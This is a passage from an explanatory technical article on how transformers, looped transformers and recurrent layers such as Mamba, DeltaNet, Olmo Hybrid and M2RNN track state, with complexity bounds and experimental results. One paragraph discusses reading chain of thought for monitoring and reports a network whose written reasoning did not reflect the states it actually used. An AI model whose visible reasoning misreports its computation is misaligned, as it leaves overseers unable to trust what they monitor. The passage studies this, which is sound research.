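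The reward alone doesn't determine the algorithm. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that moves mostly backwards and sometimes forwards until it happens to reach the right end. It earns nearly the same reward as a model that follows the chain directly, but its text can be arbitrarily long. Training favoured the direct method in their setting, though their theorem covers only a simplified network.

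Large language models also depend heavily on written steps. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Qwen3.8-27B composed two reshuffles correctly in 96 of 100 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 3 of 100 when it didn't. It was right on every tested list of 8, 16 and 32 reshuffles, writing about 230 to 250 tokens per reshuffle. On lists of 256 reshuffles, it got all the states right in only one of four. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 room swaps and 27,661 for 1,000.

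This dependence gives people who monitor AI systems a reason to read the chain of thought. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer can't solve arbitrarily long five-cup lists without doing some of its serial work in written tokens. But the bound doesn't show that the text reports the computation faithfully. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chains with false states, it learned to write the correct next state after a false one in 89.6% of cases. It probably recovered the true state from its internal activations, so the false state in the text was not the one it used.

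### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block. Running a two-layer block eight times gives a depth of 16 layers with the weights of two. The TC0 bound still applies if the number of passes is fixed. If the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can perform an associative scan, and if it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate a process sequentially, in both cases without having to write the intermediate steps in the text.

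Probes can help distinguish these mechanisms. As with ordinary layers, the number of states a probe can read should grow by one per pass under sequential simulation and double with each pass under a scan. A network could also use its passes like the layers of an ordinary deep transformer, with no fixed amount of progress per pass. *Inside the Loop* (2026) applies this reasoning to walks through a permutation, using probes, activation patching and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector.

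A network that shares weights across passes can still do different things at different passes. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a permutation for eight steps from a given starting point, with only the final answer as supervision. In a network with eight passes, readouts showed that some walks advanced mostly one step per pass and others mostly two. A researcher who examined only one kind of walk would have described the wrong algorithm for the other.

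*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a more regular mechanism for parity. The researchers recorded the vector at the answer position after each pass, grouped the vectors into clusters and estimated how often one cluster followed another. They then replaced the model's readout with a table that assigned a parity to each cluster. The results suggest that the model works like a small finite-state machine that advances with each pass. But they built the table from alternating strings, and they limit their conclusion to particular problems and inputs.

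Extra passes also don't guarantee that training succeeds. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, looped transformers handled longer sequences than ordinary transformers without a chain of thought, but both failed as sequences grew. Models with pause tokens, which add working space without recording a state, failed too.

### Why some recurrent layers stay inside TC0

A recurrent layer updates its state at every token, so it might seem to escape the bound automatically. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that the state-space models S4 and Mamba are in TC0 at log precision. Expanding their update, h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t, shows why. If the initial state is zero, then

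h_t = Σ_s (A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1)) B_s x_s.

In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying their corresponding diagonal entries. Threshold circuits can multiply and add n numbers in constant depth, which lets them compute the state h_t without computing the earlier states one by one. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so each product is a power of that matrix.

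The calculation is harder if the matrices depend on the input and mix different entries of the state. Each five-cup move can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying these matrices combines the moves. Multiplying an arbitrary list of them is therefore as hard as the five-cup game. A recurrent layer with these matrices can track the cups through any number of moves by storing their order as its state. Its updates are still linear, so training can still use a scan.

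DeltaNet, the recurrent network from the experiments with Python sessions, can swap two cups only if β can reach 2. Its matrix, I − βkkᵀ, multiplies the part of a vector along k by 1 − β, so 1 − β is one of its eigenvalues. A swap reverses the sign of the difference between the two cups' entries, which requires an eigenvalue of −1 and therefore β = 2.

One such matrix can swap two cups but can't move three cups around a cycle, which takes two swaps. A variant called DeltaProduct therefore multiplies several of these matrices for each token. In principle, a product of k − 1 of them can reorder k objects in any way.

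### Olmo Hybrid

Linear recurrent layers have a weakness that attention lacks, because a state of fixed size can't hold an arbitrarily long text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues combine the two. They started from the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and replaced attention with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. The update is

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ,

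where S is the state and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The number α makes old information fade, and the factor 2 allows negative eigenvalues. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without this extension. An interpreter therefore can't assume that every model with recurrent layers is able to track swaps in them.

A hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve tasks that neither type of layer can solve alone. Suppose a program defines a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in that list, swaps the variables' values many times and then returns the bit at the position stored in one of them, a. Attention layers alone can't follow arbitrarily many swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ, and recurrent layers alone can't store an arbitrarily long list. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers can follow the swaps to find the final value of a, and attention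 can then look up the bit at that position.

With enough blank padding tokens, a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's theorem: the attention layers translate the problem into a list of swaps, and the Gated DeltaNet layers compose them. So the TC0 bound no longer rules out a padded hybrid evaluating Boolean formulas of every shape in a single pass.

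In small code experiments, the hybrid and a pure Gated DeltaNet model, both with negative eigenvalues, tracked variables almost perfectly, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew. Without negative eigenvalues, accuracy after 128 updates was 22% for Gated DeltaNet and 36% for the hybrid, where guessing gives 20%. On the task that combines swaps with a lookup, the hybrid was essentially perfect with negative eigenvalues but fell to 57% without them, close to the 50% from guessing. These comparisons are good evidence that negative eigenvalues matter, since the rest of the design stayed the same.

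At full scale, Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a long-context benchmark with 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 compared with Olmo 3's 70.9, but part of this gain came from a different way of extending the context. With the same method as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9.

It is less clear that better state tracking caused these gains. MMLU doesn't test long sequences of updates, and the average coding score improved by less than one point after the second stage of training. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that a more expressive model learns more of the many small tasks hidden in its training text.

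### M2RNN

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, add a non-linear function to the recurrent update. Their layer computes

Z_t = tanh(H_(t−1)W + k_t v_tᵀ),

H_t = f_t H_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) Z_t,

where H is a matrix-valued state and f controls how much of the old state remains. W is the same at every token, but tanh makes the effect of an input depend on the current state. Mishra and colleagues prove that such layers can recognise every regular language. The cost is that non-linear updates don't combine in a simple scan, so the layer has to process the tokens in order during training.

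Some researchers argue that older non-linear recurrent networks performed poorly on language because their states were too small, and that a matrix-valued state fixes this. In a seven-billion-parameter hybrid, their matrix-state layers lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.4 to 0.5 points compared with Gated DeltaNet, with recurrent states a third of the size. Replacing a single recurrent layer with one of theirs gave similar accuracy gains and reduced training speed by at most 6%.

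The M2RNN state-tracking experiment used S3, which is inside TC0, so M2RNN's success doesn't show that the trained network computes anything outside TC0. After training on sequences of 128 elements, M2RNN was at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of 512. DeltaProduct with two matrices per token was nearly perfect up to 256 elements but got worse on longer sequences. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task even with negative eigenvalues. S3 includes cyclic shifts of three objects, which a single DeltaNet matrix can't perform, so this failure doesn't necessarily conflict with the Olmo Hybrid results.

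### A register outside the model

Another option is to use a language model only to read the moves and let ordinary code combine them. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* calls this an exact-state layer. A small trained selector reads the activations of a frozen model at the end of each event and picks one of the possible reshuffles. An external program then combines the reshuffles using a table of 120 × 120 products. The transformer needs only one pass, because it can interpret each event without the result of the previous one.

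With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, this system correctly read every event in all 299 test inputs of 43,687 events each, about 13 million events in total. In a repeat run on another machine, it got 298 of the 299 inputs entirely correct. Its single mistake, at event 278 of the remaining input, made all 43,410 states from that point on wrong, because the register composes whatever it receives. The company behind the system has withheld the selectors and training recipes, which limits how far others can check the result.

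A second version asks a model to list the changes in short chunks and passes the list to the same kind of register. All seven models that were tested at every length solved all five documents with 1,000 room swaps this way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took a median of 10.4 seconds per document, compared with 136.1 seconds using reasoning alone, and its average cost was 55% lower.

The register tracks the state here, so these results don't show whether the transformer could compose the moves itself. The documents were also easy to read, and a regular expression with the same kind of program solved all 15. Ordinary prose was much harder to read. On 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers, an adapted model identified the recorded change 68.8% of the time, while a baseline that used only the frequencies of past values reached 61.0%.
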